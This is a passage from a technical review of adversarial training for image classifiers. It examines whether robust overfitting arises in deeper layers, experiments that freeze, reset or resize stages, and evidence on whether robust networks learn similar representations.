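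The result hardest to reconcile with the overfitting interpretation is that the pattern in the later layers disappeared when Cianfarani and colleagues trained with TRADES instead of PGD. Rice and colleagues saw robust overfitting with TRADES on CIFAR-10, where robust error rose by 6.5 points. If the TRADES network of Cianfarani and colleagues overfitted in the same way, overfitting can happen without the jumps in CKA. They did not report how far its robust accuracy fell, so we don't know whether it did.

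Gradient instability would explain the difference between PGD training and TRADES. In experiments with random labels, Dong and colleagues found that TRADES gradients were much more stable than PGD gradients, partly because TRADES also trains on the clean images. PGD training could not fit random labels at all, while TRADES fitted nearly all of them. The two methods may therefore overfit to a similar degree but change very differently during training, even though they end up with similar representations. Gradient instability doesn't explain why the jumps at 8/255 start only at about epoch 30, and that timing is the best argument that they have some connection with overfitting.

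Cianfarani and colleagues also followed training against JPEG and Gabor noise. With Gabor noise, the later layers changed less, possibly because the attack is weaker. The Gabor network's robust accuracy was only 7 points higher on training data than on test data, so it again overfit little. With JPEG noise, where the gap was 46 points, the last stage changed even more than in ℓ∞ training, but the pooling layer settled more smoothly.

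The JPEG result suggests that much of the change in the last stage never reaches the classifier. After one more normalisation and ReLU, pooling averages each channel over all positions. If a feature moves from one corner of the map to another, the last stage's CKA can drop while the averages stay the same, so the pooling layer is the better guide to changes that could affect predictions.

### Whether the deeper layers cause the overfitting

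Detecting overfitting requires comparing training images with new ones, but each CKA curve uses a single set of images. The curve shows that a layer is changing, but it would look much the same if the layer were learning something useful. Deep layers also change a good deal in the first epochs, when accuracy on new images is rising, in both standard and robust networks. Overfitting could be measured directly by training a probe on each layer at several epochs and comparing its robust accuracy on training and test images. If the network overfits in its deeper layers, the gap between the two accuracies would widen there and stay narrow in the first two stages.

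How fast a layer is changing is a poor measure of how much the network has overfitted. In the experiments of Rice and colleagues, robust test error kept rising after its low point until training ended. But in Cianfarani and colleagues' wide networks, the last layer was becoming stable again near the end of training. Similarity to epoch 100 has to reach 1 at epoch 100, but comparisons between other late epochs also show the layer becoming stable.

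It is also uncertain when the overfitting began, because Cianfarani and colleagues dated it by the validation loss, which can rise while accuracy stays the same. If a network already misclassifies an image and the probability it gives the correct class falls from 20% to 2%, the loss on that image rises from 1.6 to 3.9, but the accuracy doesn't change. Plotting robust accuracy next to the CKA curves would show whether both change at the same epoch. The learning-rate schedule belongs on the same plot, since lowering the learning rate can trigger overfitting and also affects how much the layers change.

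Even if the deeper layers change exactly when robust accuracy falls, the cause could be in earlier layers. A layer's activations can change while its own weights stay fixed, because its input comes from the layers before it. Suppose that after epoch 30 only the weights of the first four of the twelve residual units change, and that this adds unrelated variation with 5% of the variance of the original activations. By the simple model used earlier for attacks, the CKA between the old and new activations after the fourth unit is 0.999, so the first stage appears almost unchanged. If each of the other eight units multiplies the relative variance of that change by 1.5, the CKA after the last unit is 0.62.

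Amplification on that scale may be unrealistic in a robust network, which has learned to stop small changes in the input from growing. But changes add up even without amplification. If each of the twelve units contributed unrelated variation with 10% of the original variance, the CKA would be 0.93 after four units, 0.78 after eight and 0.64 after twelve. The change would appear to be mostly in the deeper layers, although every unit had changed by the same amount.

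Researchers could try to locate the cause by combining weights from different epochs of the same training run. They could join the first two stages from the best epoch to the last stage from the final epoch, and vice versa, then generate new attacks against each combined network. If robust test accuracy fell only when the last stage came from the final epoch, the damage would be in that stage. The normalisation statistics would need recalculating, but the parts should fit together fairly well because the first two stages change so little, as measured by CKA. Intervening during training also gives causal evidence. *The Effectiveness of Random Forgetting for Robust Generalization* (2024) reports that resetting weights in the later layers narrows the gap between robust training and test accuracy.

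## Experiments that freeze, reset or resize particular layers

A CKA curve can show that a layer changes while robust accuracy is falling, but not whether the change causes the fall. To get better evidence of causation, researchers freeze one part of the network, reset its weights or change its size, then measure robust accuracy on new images. If the last stage causes robust overfitting, restricting it should reduce the drop in robust test accuracy from the best epoch to the final one, and an equal restriction on an earlier stage should reduce it less.

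An equal restriction is hard to arrange, because later stages have far more weights. The number of channels doubles from one stage to the next, so a typical convolution has four times as many weights as one in the stage before. These are the approximate counts for two of the networks in this section:

| Stage | ResNet-18 | WRN-34-10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 million (1%) | 2.1 million (5%) |
| 2 | 0.52 million (5%) | 8.8 million (19%) |
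| 3 | 2.1 million (19%) | 35.2 million (76%) |
| 4 | 8.4 million (75%) | none |

Resetting half of the last stage of a ResNet-18 changes 57 times as many weights as resetting half of the first. If the two resets have different effects, the reason could be the stage's depth or its size.

### Freezing the first stage

Cianfarani and colleagues used freezing to check one of their CKA results. In a WRN-28-5 trained adversarially on CIFAR-10, the first stage's representations approached their final state and levelled off after about 20 epochs. The researchers froze this stage at different points in the first 40 epochs, trained the other stages until epoch 100, and recorded each run's highest robust validation accuracy.

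Robust accuracy was about 43% when the first stage was frozen after two epochs. It rose steadily with later freezing until about epoch 20, then stayed between 46% and 47%. CKA therefore gave a good estimate of when the first stage could be frozen without lowering robust accuracy. Freezing after two epochs lowered it by only three or four points, either because the stage learns most of what it needs by then or because the later stages can compensate. Freezing the stage before any training would help distinguish these explanations.

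The experiment doesn't test where robust overfitting comes from. Cianfarani and colleagues recorded only the best accuracy in each run, so their results leave out any drop after the peak. They also didn't freeze the later stages for comparison.

They aimed to make training more efficient, but freezing the first stage saves little computation in adversarial training. The attack needs gradients with respect to the pixels, which have to pass through the frozen stage at every step. With ten attack steps per update and about a third of the computation in the first stage, the saving is roughly 3%.

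### Resetting weights during training

*The Effectiveness of Random Forgetting for Robust Generalization* proposes FOMO, a method that repeatedly replaces some of a network's weights with new random values. The main experiments trained a PreActResNet-18, a variant of ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs with a budget of 8/255. Resetting began at epoch 105, soon after the first cut in the learning rate. Every five epochs, the method reset a random 3.5% of the weights in the last two of the network's four stages, and the network then relearned them through ordinary adversarial training.

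FOMO has two other components. It keeps a second copy of the network whose weights are a running average of the trained ones, and it penalises the trained network for making predictions that differ from those of the copy. The researchers added the components one at a time and measured robust test accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack:

| Method | Best epoch (%) | Final epoch (%) | Fall, in points |
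|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 52.3 | 44.4 | 7.9 |
| With resetting | 52.3 | 48.9 | 3.5 |
| With resetting and averaging | 55.4 | 52.8 | 2.6 |
| With all three components | 56.7 | 56.5 | 0.2 |

Resetting alone removed more than half of the fall in accuracy. It left the best accuracy unchanged, probably because the best epoch came before the first reset. The other two components together contributed more to the final accuracy than resetting did, so the full method's results are weak evidence about particular layers. Under AutoAttack, resetting alone raised the final accuracy only from 42.6% to 44.6%.

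A separate experiment reset half of the weights in one stage at a time. Resetting early stages often lowered robust test accuracy, but the network could still fit its training images. Resetting either of the last two stages narrowed the gap between robust training and test accuracy. The paper attributes this difference to later layers being more able to memorise and early layers having more general features.

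The design can't separate that explanation from the effect of stage size. Resetting half of the first stage replaces about 74,000 weights, while resetting half of the last replaces 4.2 million, so the later reset erases far more of whatever the network has memorised. Early resets also disturb every layer that follows, since those layers learned to work with the old features, and this may partly explain a drop in test accuracy after an early reset.

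### Retraining some stages and freezing others

In *Conserve-Update-Revise to Cure Generalization and Robustness Trade-off in Adversarial Training*, the researchers first trained a ResNet-18 on clean CIFAR-10 images. They then reset one or more of its four stages and trained only those stages adversarially, while the other stages kept their weights from standard training. They tried nine combinations of stages.

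Retraining only the first stage lowered both clean and robust accuracy. Retraining only the first two reduced robust overfitting but also lowered overall accuracy. Retraining the second and third stages was the best compromise. It gave higher clean and robust accuracy than adversarial training of the whole network and kept robust test accuracy fairly stable. Robust overfitting returned when the third and fourth stages were retrained. Fine-tuning the chosen stages without resetting them first produced much the same pattern.

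These results fit the idea that the last stage is responsible, but they also correlate with the number of trainable weights. The first two stages have about 6% of the network's weights, the second and third have 23%, and the last two have 94%. A network that can change 94% of its weights can memorise nearly as much as one that can change all of them. Overfitting is also harder to see when accuracy is low, because a network that never becomes very robust can't lose much robustness.

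The starting weights also matter, because the frozen stages here came from a standard network, whereas adversarial training normally begins with random weights. When the first two stages are frozen, any amplification of the attack by those standard layers passes to the later stages. This may lead the later stages to memorise individual images more than they would if the earlier layers were robust.

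### Choosing weights by their gradients

The CURE method developed from these experiments chooses individual weights instead of whole stages. It starts with a network trained on clean images and scores each weight $w$ by how strongly it affects the loss on clean and adversarial images:

$$\mathrm{RGP}(w) = \alpha\left\|\frac{\partial L(x_{\text{clean}})}{\partial w}\right\| + (1-\alpha)\left\|\frac{\partial L(x_{\text{adv}})}{\partial w}\right\|$$

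RGP stands for robust gradient prominence, and α sets the importance of clean images. At each update, CURE leaves the lowest-scoring weights unchanged. In a ResNet-18, these are the bottom 30%. With the ResNet-18 setting of α = 0.1, a weight with a clean gradient of 0.5 and an adversarial gradient of 0.1 scores 0.14. A weight with a clean gradient of 0.1 and an adversarial gradient of 0.3 scores 0.28, so it is more likely to change.

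Like FOMO, CURE also keeps a running average of the weights and penalises predictions that differ from those of the averaged network. (The two papers share two authors.) An experiment on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 tested the gradient rule and the averaging separately:

| Components | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy, PGD (%) | Robust accuracy, AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 82.4 | 52.8 | 48.4 |
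| Gradient rule | 81.3 | 53.2 | 49.1 |
| Averaging | 83.3 | 51.6 | 47.4 |
| Both | 86.8 | 54.9 | 49.7 |

By itself, the rule lowers clean accuracy by about one point and raises robust accuracy by less than one point. These small effects are unsurprising because the rule cancels only the smallest changes. If the gradients followed a normal distribution, the smallest 30% would account for about 1.5% of their total squared size. Most of the gain in clean accuracy appears only when the two components are used together, and the paper doesn't explain why in detail.

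On a WRN-34-10, CURE had a clean accuracy of 87.1%, compared with 84.7% for TRADES, but its robust accuracy under AutoAttack was slightly lower, at 52.1% compared with 53.0%. CURE showed no robust overfitting on either network in that test, as its accuracy was the same at the best and last epochs. The results for its separate components don't include the drop in accuracy between those epochs, so the averaging may be the main reason for the lack of overfitting. In the FOMO experiments, averaging and the matching penalty together removed most of the drop that remained after resetting.

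### The layers on which robustness depends

Resetting or freezing a stage shows what happens when training changes. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Generalization of Adversarial Training via Robust Critical Fine-Tuning*, instead asked which layers a finished robust network can least afford to have altered. For each layer $i$ with weights $\theta_i$, they searched for the small change $\Delta_i$ that raises the loss on adversarial images the most:

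$$\mathrm{MRC}_i = \max_{\|\Delta_i\| \le 0.1\|\theta_i\|} \; R(\theta + \Delta_i) - R(\theta)$$

Here $R$ is the loss on adversarial images, and the change to the layer's weights can be at most a tenth of their size. To save time, Zhu and colleagues made the adversarial images once, from the original network, and did not update them as the weights changed.

They tested a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with ten-step PGD at 8/255. The most critical layer was a convolution in the last unit of the fourth stage. The worst change to its weights raised the loss by 12.94 and lowered robust accuracy by 53 points, to almost zero. For the least critical layer, in the second stage, the loss rose by 0.09 and robust accuracy fell by less than three points. The last stage therefore seems essential to robustness, even if it also contributes to robust overfitting. The comparison again depends partly on size,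 since the most critical layer has 16 times as many weights as the least critical one, and so many more directions in which a change could do harm.

Zhu and colleagues then fine-tuned the network on clean images for ten epochs, changing either one layer or all of them. Clean accuracy rose from 81.5% to between 83.3% and 83.6% each time. Robust accuracy stayed at about 53.6% when only the least critical layer changed, but dropped to 52.5% when only the most critical layer changed and to 52.7% when all layers did. The gain in clean accuracy fits Balogh and Jelasity's finding that a stitching layer trained on clean images recovers some of the lost clean accuracy.

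Fine-tuning the most critical layer therefore lowered robustness by only about one point, compared with 53 points in the worst case. MRC measures the most damage that a small change could do, and ordinary fine-tuning does not search for that change. The comparison is also tilted towards the least critical layer, because Zhu and colleagues chose a mixture of its original and fine-tuned weights that preserved robustness. However, their plots of the full range of mixtures also favour that layer.

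The role of early layers is less clear. *The Effectiveness of Random Forgetting* cites two earlier studies as evidence that early layers contribute more to robustness than later ones. Robustness could depend on both, since robust early layers limit how much an adversarial perturbation grows as it passes through the network, and the last layers still have to separate the classes.

### A smaller last stage

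The largest set of interventions changes the architecture before training. In *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2021) started with a WRN-34-10, which has five residual units in each of its three stages. They gave each stage 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 units, trained all 125 combinations on CIFAR-10 with ten-step PGD at 8/255, and measured robustness under a 20-step attack.

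The five most robust networks all had only one or three units in the last stage. The best had nine units in the first stage, seven in the second and one in the third. It reached a robust accuracy of about 54% with half the weights of the standard design, which ranked 45th at about 52%. When Huang and colleagues varied one stage at a time, removing units from the first two stages lowered robustness and removing them from the third raised it. But removing the third stage completely lowered robustness by about two points.

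Width had a similar effect. Narrowing the last stage from ten times the basic width to four times raised robust accuracy to 55.0% and cut the number of weights from about 46 million to 17 million. Narrowing it further to twice the basic width was harmful. Narrowing the first two stages lowered robustness, at least down to four times the basic width.

Huang and colleagues changed the width of networks directly and found that the early stages were the ones that benefited from extra width. This contradicts Cianfarani and colleagues, who had used similarity scores to compare robust networks of different widths and suggested that extra width early in a network may not be particularly useful.

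Huang and colleagues attribute the result to a trade-off. A network needs enough capacity to fit the adversarial images, but more units and channels can also make its output more sensitive to small changes in the input. They measured this sensitivity after every residual unit as

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{x_i'} \frac{\|f(x_i)-f(x_i')\|_1}{\|x_i-x_i'\|_\infty}$$

where $f$ is the network up to that unit and $x_i'$ is an allowed perturbation of image $x_i$. This comes close to the measurement needed to locate where a network amplifies an attack. Sensitivity rose with depth inside each stage and dropped at the start of the next. However, the measure adds up the changes in all activations without dividing by their usual size. Part of the drop may occur simply because each new stage has half as many activations as the one before.

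The sensitivity results do not fully explain why only the last stage should be small. Narrowing the second stage also made the whole network less sensitive but did not improve robustness. Huang and colleagues suggest that the last stage matters more because it is closer to the output.

Later work supports the design rule. *RobArch* (2023) tested networks based on ResNet-50, whose four stages normally have 3, 4, 6 and 3 units. The most robust arrangement had 5, 8, 13 and 1. The agreement is notable because ResNet-50 has a different type of residual unit and an extra stage. But *RobArch* compared robust accuracy, and a more robust network doesn't necessarily overfit less.

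### Whether a smaller last stage reduces robust overfitting

Huang and colleagues report accuracy at both the best and the final epoch, so their results can be used to check this. They compared two WRN-34 networks of almost equal size, with about 66 and 68 million weights. One was 12 times the basic width throughout, while the other was 20 times the basic width in its first two stages and 8 times in the last, giving it about 25 million weights in that stage instead of 51 million.

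The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the 20-step attack. MART is a form of adversarial training that puts more emphasis on misclassified images.

| Training method | Equal widths: best, final (%) | Fall, in points | Narrower last stage: best, final (%) | Fall, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 53.1, 49.9 | 3.2 | 55.4, 51.1 | 4.3 |
| TRADES | 56.0, 53.0 | 3.0 | 57.7, 55.2 | 2.5 |
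| MART | 58.0, 54.3 | 3.7 | 59.1, 56.3 | 2.8 |

The network with the narrower last stage was more robust at both epochs under every training method. Between those epochs, its robustness fell slightly less than the other network's with TRADES and MART but more with PGD, the method for which Cianfarani and colleagues saw the late changes in the deeper layers. Under AutoAttack, the two networks' falls with PGD training were almost equal, at 3.1 and 3.3 points. Halving the width of the last stage therefore raised robustness but did not reliably reduce robust overfitting. Neither network overfitted noticeably when the researchers added 500,000 training images.

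A smaller last stage did reduce the fall in three other architectures trained with PGD. The largest reduction was from 4.8 to 2.7 points, in a network designed by an automated search. The three networks also shrank overall, by as much as 62%, so the improvement may come from having fewer weights in total.

### Catastrophic overfitting starts in the early layers

Layer experiments on catastrophic overfitting, the sudden loss of robustness in single-step training, lead to the opposite conclusion about which layers are involved, but this is a different failure from robust overfitting. Catastrophic overfitting takes only a few training iterations, and the network still resists the single-step attack it trains on. Robust overfitting develops more slowly, also affects multi-step training, and usually leaves the network with much of its robustness.

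Lin, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Layer-Aware Analysis of Catastrophic Overfitting*, trained a PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with single-step attacks at 16/255. They added random noise to the weights of one layer at a time and measured how much the loss changed. When the network was at its most robust, the early layers were less sensitive than the later ones. As catastrophic overfitting began, the early layers became sensitive first, and afterwards they were the most sensitive.

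Removing weights from the collapsed network gave more direct evidence. When Lin and colleagues removed the largest 10% of weights in layers 1 to 5, accuracy under the single-step attack dropped by 22 points, while accuracy under PGD rose to 2.65%. The same treatment of layers 14 to 17 had less effect, even though those layers have far more weights. They concluded that a few large early weights act as a shortcut, which defeats the single-step attack without making the network robust. The recovery under PGD was very small, so these weights can't be the whole problem.

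To prevent the collapse, Lin and colleagues perturb the weights during training, most strongly in the early layers and progressively less in deeper ones. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* reports the same distortion in the early layers and recommends the same remedy. FOMO, which aims to reduce robust overfitting, changes only the later stages, so results about one kind of overfitting don't reliably show which layers matter in the other.

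### Depth or number of weights

The interventions support a limited version of the claim that robust overfitting comes from the deeper layers. Resetting weights in those layers reduces the overfitting, and training mainly those layers is enough to produce it, so much of the memorisation probably takes place in the last stages. But these stages also contribute to robustness, since they contain the layer most critical to it, and removing the last stage completely makes the network less robust.

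The number of weights could explain most of the evidence from resetting and retraining. In a ResNet-18, the last two stages hold 94% of the weights, so they would contain most of the memorisation even if it were spread evenly over all the weights. Total size matters too, because the gap between robust training and test accuracy grows with width. But size probably isn't the whole explanation. Rice and colleagues found that double descent, in which test error falls, rises and falls again as a network grows or trains for longer, does not explain robust overfitting. Huang and colleagues compared networks of equal size and found that the placement of the weights also affects robustness, although its effect on overfitting depends on the training method.

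Their network with the narrower last stage would help separate the effect of depth from that of size, because its second stage is the largest, with about 35 million weights compared with 25 million in the third. Researchers could reset the same number of weights in each stage, on the same schedule, and compare how far robust test accuracy falls. If resetting the third stage still helped most, depth would matter independently of size. If all the resets helped equally, the ordinary ResNet results would mostly reflect how the weights are distributed across stages.

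## Whether robust networks resemble one another

Most experiments on robust networks use only a few architectures, and many use a single trained network. The findings extend to other robust networks only if robust networks have a lot in common. In *If you've trained one you've trained them all*, Jones, Springer and colleagues (2022) argued that they do.

The universality hypothesis holds that all networks trained for the same task end up highly similar. Taken strictly, this is unlikely, since networks with almost equal accuracy often make different predictions. A later version limits the claim to adversarially robust networks, which should learn similar representations when trained for the same task, "regardless of exact training conditions", meaning the architecture, random initialization and training settings.

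The reasoning is that robustness limits what a network can learn. Many different functions classify clean images well, but far fewer also give stable answers under every allowed perturbation. If the limit is tight enough, even networks with very different architectures will learn similar functions. The hypothesis is about similarity among robust networks, so their low similarity to standard networks doesn't count against it.

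### Image inversion

Two networks can have a high CKA on ordinary photographs even if they rely on different features, because some features nearly always occur together. For example, one network might have a single neuron, which detects hulls, and another a single neuron, which detects open water. In a set of 1,000 photographs, 100 show ships with visible hulls, and 90 of those ships are on open water. Ten of the other photographs also show open water. The linear CKA between the two networks on this set is 0.79, although they have no feature in common.

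Jones and colleagues dealt with this problem by image inversion, which builds a new version of an image for one particular network, here called A:

1. Choose a target image and, at random, a seed image from a different class.
2. Run the target through network A and record the activations of its last hidden layer.
3. Adjust the pixels of the seed by gradient descent until its activations in A are close to those of the target.
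4. Repeat this for many pairs, then run the inverted images through A and a second network B, and calculate the similarity of their representations.

If $f$ gives the activations of A's last hidden layer, $x$ is the target and $x'$ is the image that starts out as the seed, step 3 minimises

$$\frac{\|f(x')-f(x)\|_2}{\|f(x)\|_2}$$

A feature of the target that A doesn't use has no effect on this distance, so gradient descent doesn't add it to the image. Suppose A is the hull network, the target is a ship and the seed is a frog. The inverted image gains a hull but no water. Whether it contains water now depends on the seed, not the target. If inversion changes only the hulls, the CKA between the two networks falls from 0.79 to about 0.01.

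The average CKA between nine standard architectures was 0.67 on ordinary ImageNet images but much lower on inverted images. Jones and colleagues then found that the similarity between architectures increased with their robustness, and concluded that robust networks tend towards a universal set of representations.

Standard networks could share many visible features despite their low similarity scores. Klabunde and colleagues show examples in which an image inverted for a standard network looks almost exactly like its seed. Changes that a person can barely see, like those in an adversarial example, make the network's activations match those of the target. Another standard network may not respond to these changes, so its activations still mostly reflect the seed. The low score therefore shows that the two networks don't share the same fragile patterns.

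Images inverted for robust networks contain recognisable parts of the target. In one example, inversion adds a fish's fins and texture to the seed image, but not the dark background of the original photograph. Any network that uses fins can respond to them, so some of the increase in similarity with robustness may come from the inverted images, because only those made for the more robust networks have visible features of the target.

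### A retest on three datasets

Klabunde and colleagues noted that the evidence for the modified hypothesis concerned representations and not predictions, that much of it relied on CKA, and that all of it came from ImageNet. They repeated the comparisons on ImageNet-1k, its 100-class subset ImageNet-100, and CIFAR-10. They used ℓ2 training budgets of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 3, stopping at 1 for CIFAR-10 because its images are much smaller. Each comparison paired two networks trained on the same dataset with the same budget. For inverted images, they tested every pair twice, once with the images made for each network.

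They applied CKA, Procrustes, Jaccard similarity and RTD to the last hidden layer:

| Dataset | Architectures | Ordinary images | Inverted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k | 7 | Similarity rises with robustness on all four measures | Similarity rises with robustness |
| ImageNet-100 | 4 | Only Jaccard similarity has a significant correlation with robustness | Similarity rises with robustness |
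| CIFAR-10 | 7 | Only Jaccard similarity has a significant correlation with robustness | Similarity rises with robustness |

Because the measures agree, the original result is unlikely to be a quirk of CKA. The choice of dataset matters more. On ImageNet-100, the similarity between networks was high, which may have left little room for robustness to increase it. That can't explain the result on CIFAR-10, where similarity was not high.

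The CIFAR-10 networks are a poor test of the hypothesis, though. Klabunde and colleagues trained them with almost the same settings as their ImageNet networks, and the results were uneven. The standard ResNeXt-50 reached only 81.5% clean accuracy and the widest standard network 82.5%, whereas a standard WRN-28-10 reaches about 95%. At a budget of 1, clean accuracy ranged from 57.5% to 86.1%. The ResNet-18 trained at a budget of 0.5 was more accurate on clean images but less robust than the one trained at 0.25. A larger training budget would normally increase robustness, though the larger attack used in testing may explain the difference. Networks that differ so much in quality could have different representations even if well-trained robust networks converge.

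The ImageNet-1k results have a smaller problem of the same kind. The DenseNet-161 is missing at budgets of 0.25 and 0.5, and its robust accuracy is 13.3% at a budget of 1 but 62.7% at 3. The rise in similarity between budgets of 1 and 3 may partly reflect a better-trained DenseNet-161 replacing a badly trained one. Since it is one of seven architectures, it probably doesn't account for the whole trend.

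### Similar representations and different predictions

If robust networks were strictly universal, they would also make nearly the same predictions. Klabunde and colleagues measured this with the agreement rate, which is the share of images that two networks assign to the same class. They also used Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares all the class probabilities and so distinguishes a narrow disagreement from a confident one.

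On ordinary images, average agreement fell as robustness increased, and divergence varied more between pairs of networks. On inverted images, predictions became more alike by both measures on ImageNet-1k and CIFAR-10, but clear differences remained even between the most robust networks.

Lower accuracy may explain part of the fall in agreement. Two networks that both classify an image correctly must agree, but two that both misclassify it can predict different classes from the 999 incorrect ones in ImageNet. With standard training, the ResNet-18 and the widest ResNet in the study have accuracies of 69.8% and 77.9%, so both would be right on 54% of images if their errors were unrelated. With adversarial training at a budget of 3, their accuracies are 53.1% and 69.7%, and both would be right on 37% of images under the same assumption.

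Klabunde and colleagues checked whether the differences in accuracy forced agreement down, and found that higher agreement was still possible. For the two robust networks in this example, the upper limit is 83%. But lower accuracy reduces the expected agreement even when agreement is well below that limit. They also note that agreement rose with robustness when measured relative to the range between its lowest and highest possible values, but they give this little weight because the lowest possible value is unrealistic. A fairer test would be whether robust networks make the same mistakes more often than their accuracies alone would predict.

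Even with that caveat, it is odd that representations become more alike while predictions do not. Klabunde and colleagues tested whether the disagreements come from a group of images that the two networks represent differently, which an overall similarity score could miss. For the most robust ImageNet-1k networks, they compared images on which the networks agreed with images on which they disagreed. With CKA, Procrustes and RTD, the representations were more similar for the images on which the networks disagreed. Jaccard similarity was slightly lower for those images, by less than one of the ten neighbours it uses.

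The remaining candidate is the final linear layer, which turns a representation into class scores. Two networks can have identical representations, with a CKA of 1, and still weight them differently in this layer. With two classes, each network's prediction depends on which side of a line an image falls. If the images are spread evenly in all directions around the point where the two networks' lines cross, and the lines are θ degrees apart, the networks disagree on θ/180 of the images, or one in ten at 18 degrees. With 1,000 classes, many of them similar breeds of dog, there are many more boundaries where the networks can disagree.

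Klabunde and colleagues removed the final layer of each robust network trained at a budget of 3 and trained a new one for 30 epochs on the frozen features. The new classifiers agreed with one another more often than the original classifiers of either the robust or the standard networks did. The exceptions were pairs with the ResNet-18, whose new classifier performed badly. The new classifiers agreed more even though they were less accurate than the original ones, and lower accuracy normally reduces agreement. They were also somewhat less robust.

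The proposed explanation is that a network's early layers settle first and its last layers much later. The final layer may therefore spend most of training on features that are still changing, and have too little time after they stop to reach the same solution in every network. This is plausible, but the retraining also differed from the original adversarial training in other ways, including the optimiser and, it seems, the use of ordinary images without attacks. Retraining the final layer adversarially would show which difference matters. Retraining the final layers of the standard networks too would make the comparison between the two groups fairer, because the standard networks might also agree more afterwards.

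### Changes that both networks ignore

Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances*, used inversion to ask a slightly different question. If network A can't tell two images apart, can network B? Their measure is called STIR, for similarity through inverted representations. It starts with a set of images $X$ and finds a second set $X'$ that has almost the same activations in A. It then calculates how similar B's representations of the two sets are:

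$$\mathrm{STIR}(B \mid A) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{X'} \mathrm{CKA}\big(B(X),\,B(X')\big)$$

The sum covers $k$ different sets of inverted images. CKA here compares a network with itself, so B can score highly even if it arranges images very differently from A, as long as it also ignores the changes that A ignores. Unlike ordinary CKA between two networks, STIR can have a different value in each direction. The inverted images start from random pixels, whereas Jones and colleagues started from photographs.

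Nanda and colleagues trained pairs of ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 from different random starting points. They trained the robust networks with an ℓ2 perturbation budget of 1. The last column gives the share of inverted images that both networks in a pair assign to the same class.

| Network A (images inverted for it) | Network B (tested on them) | CKA between A and B | STIR | Same prediction |
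|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Another standard network | 0.97 | 0.56–0.61 | 35–52% |
| Robust | Another robust network | 0.94 | 0.93–0.94 | 89–90% |
| Robust | Standard | 0.54 | 0.51 | 56% |
| Standard | Robust | 0.54 | 0.41 | 14% |

Ordinary CKA is very high for both the standard pair and the robust pair, so it can't be used to detect that the standard networks ignore different things. Nanda and colleagues argue that any measure computed only from activations on a fixed set of images has this limitation. Measuring an invariance requires changing the input, because an invariance concerns how the network responds to such changes.

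In the retest's CIFAR-10 results, the standard networks are well trained and share an architecture. Adversarial training doesn't raise their CKA on ordinary images, but it was already 0.97 and could hardly have risen much. The increase in similarity on inverted images seems to be the more general result, while the increase on ordinary images depends on how similar the standard networks already were.

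The last two rows fit another finding by Jones and colleagues, that robust networks overlap asymmetrically with standard ones. A standard network responds to the visible features in an image inverted for a robust network, because it uses many of those features too. A robust network responds little to most of the fragile patterns in an image inverted for a standard network. One would expect this asymmetry if standard networks use robust features plus many fragile ones, as Ilyas and colleagues' account suggests. The asymmetry would also be compatible with a low CKA between the two kinds of network on ordinary images, since the fragile features could account for much of the variance in the standard network.

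Adversarial training also raised STIR between different architectures (two ResNets and two VGG networks) and between networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. However, STIR depended heavily on the training method. Nanda and colleagues compared ResNet-18 networks trained with PGD, TRADES and MART, all with similar clean and robust accuracy. Scores across the layers were only about 0.5, far below those for two networks trained with PGD. According to the paper's figure caption, the pair trained with PGD and TRADES was an exception.

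The result for networks trained with MART is the strongest evidence against the broad form of the hypothesis, which is supposed to hold under any training conditions. It also suggests that high STIR scores aren't just a by-product of robustness. If visible features in the inverted images were enough to give any two robust networks a high score, the networks trained with MART would have scored highly too.

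The inverted images in these comparisons were essentially arbitrary choices among the many that A can't distinguish from the originals. Nanda and colleagues also searched for the ones that changed B's representation the most. With these images, STIR fell below 0.1 for every pair, including the pair of robust networks. So even two networks that usually ignore the same changes each ignore some that the other does not.

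The frame CKA of Kvinge and colleagues could further test this, because it can also compare layers from different networks. Two robust architectures might arrange whole photographs similarly but respond differently to a slight rotation or change of hue, as distant layers within one robust network appear to do. The measure would also avoid a weakness of inversion, because the researcher chooses the changes in advance and applies the same ones to both networks.

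### Networks of different widths

The results so far mostly concern the last hidden layer. Cianfarani and colleagues compared networks at twelve depths, one for each residual unit of a Wide ResNet. They trained standard and robust networks on CIFAR-10 at every width from 1 to 10 and calculated CKA between each pair of widths on clean images.

Robust networks of different widths had very similar early layers, but their representations varied widely in the last stage. Standard networks showed the opposite pattern, differing more in the early layers and becoming very similar near the output.

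The variation in the last stage may come from differences in how well the networks fit their training data. The narrowest robust network fits only about half of its attacked training images, while the widest fits nearly all of them. Standard networks of every width fit nearly all of their clean training images. The wide robust networks also overfit far more than the narrow ones, and overfitting is associated with large changes in the later layers.

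STIR gives almost the opposite result for networks that differ only in their random initialization. Nanda and colleagues found that two standard networks share fewer invariances in later layers than in early ones, while two robust networks have almost equally high scores at all depths. The disagreement is less serious than it looks because early layers discard little information, so an image with the same early activations as the original must look nearly the same. Almost any other network will then respond to both images in the same way, and STIR will be high whether or not the two networks have learned similar features.

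Near the output, the two measures can also differ because two standard networks can use different features to gather the same classes into similar clusters. The similar clusters give the networks a high CKA on ordinary photographs, but the difference in features shows up on inverted images.

### Networks trained against different attacks

The threat model used in training might also affect a robust network's representation. Cianfarani and colleagues compared WRN-28-10 networks trained against ℓ∞, ℓ2, JPEG, Gabor and snow attacks, again using CKA and clean images. The heatmap comparing the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 networks looked much like one comparing two networks trained against the same attack.

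This makes sense because the two threat models share many perturbations. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, an ℓ2 perturbation of length 1 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image changes each value by about 4.6 levels out of 255, well within the ℓ∞ budget of 8 levels. A perturbation that uses the full ℓ∞ budget everywhere has an ℓ2 length of 1.74, which exceeds the ℓ2 budget of 1, but not by much.

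The ℓ∞ network was also more similar to the JPEG network than to the Gabor or snow networks. The JPEG attack uses an ℓ∞-like limit on its changes too, but applies it to the encoded image instead of the pixels.

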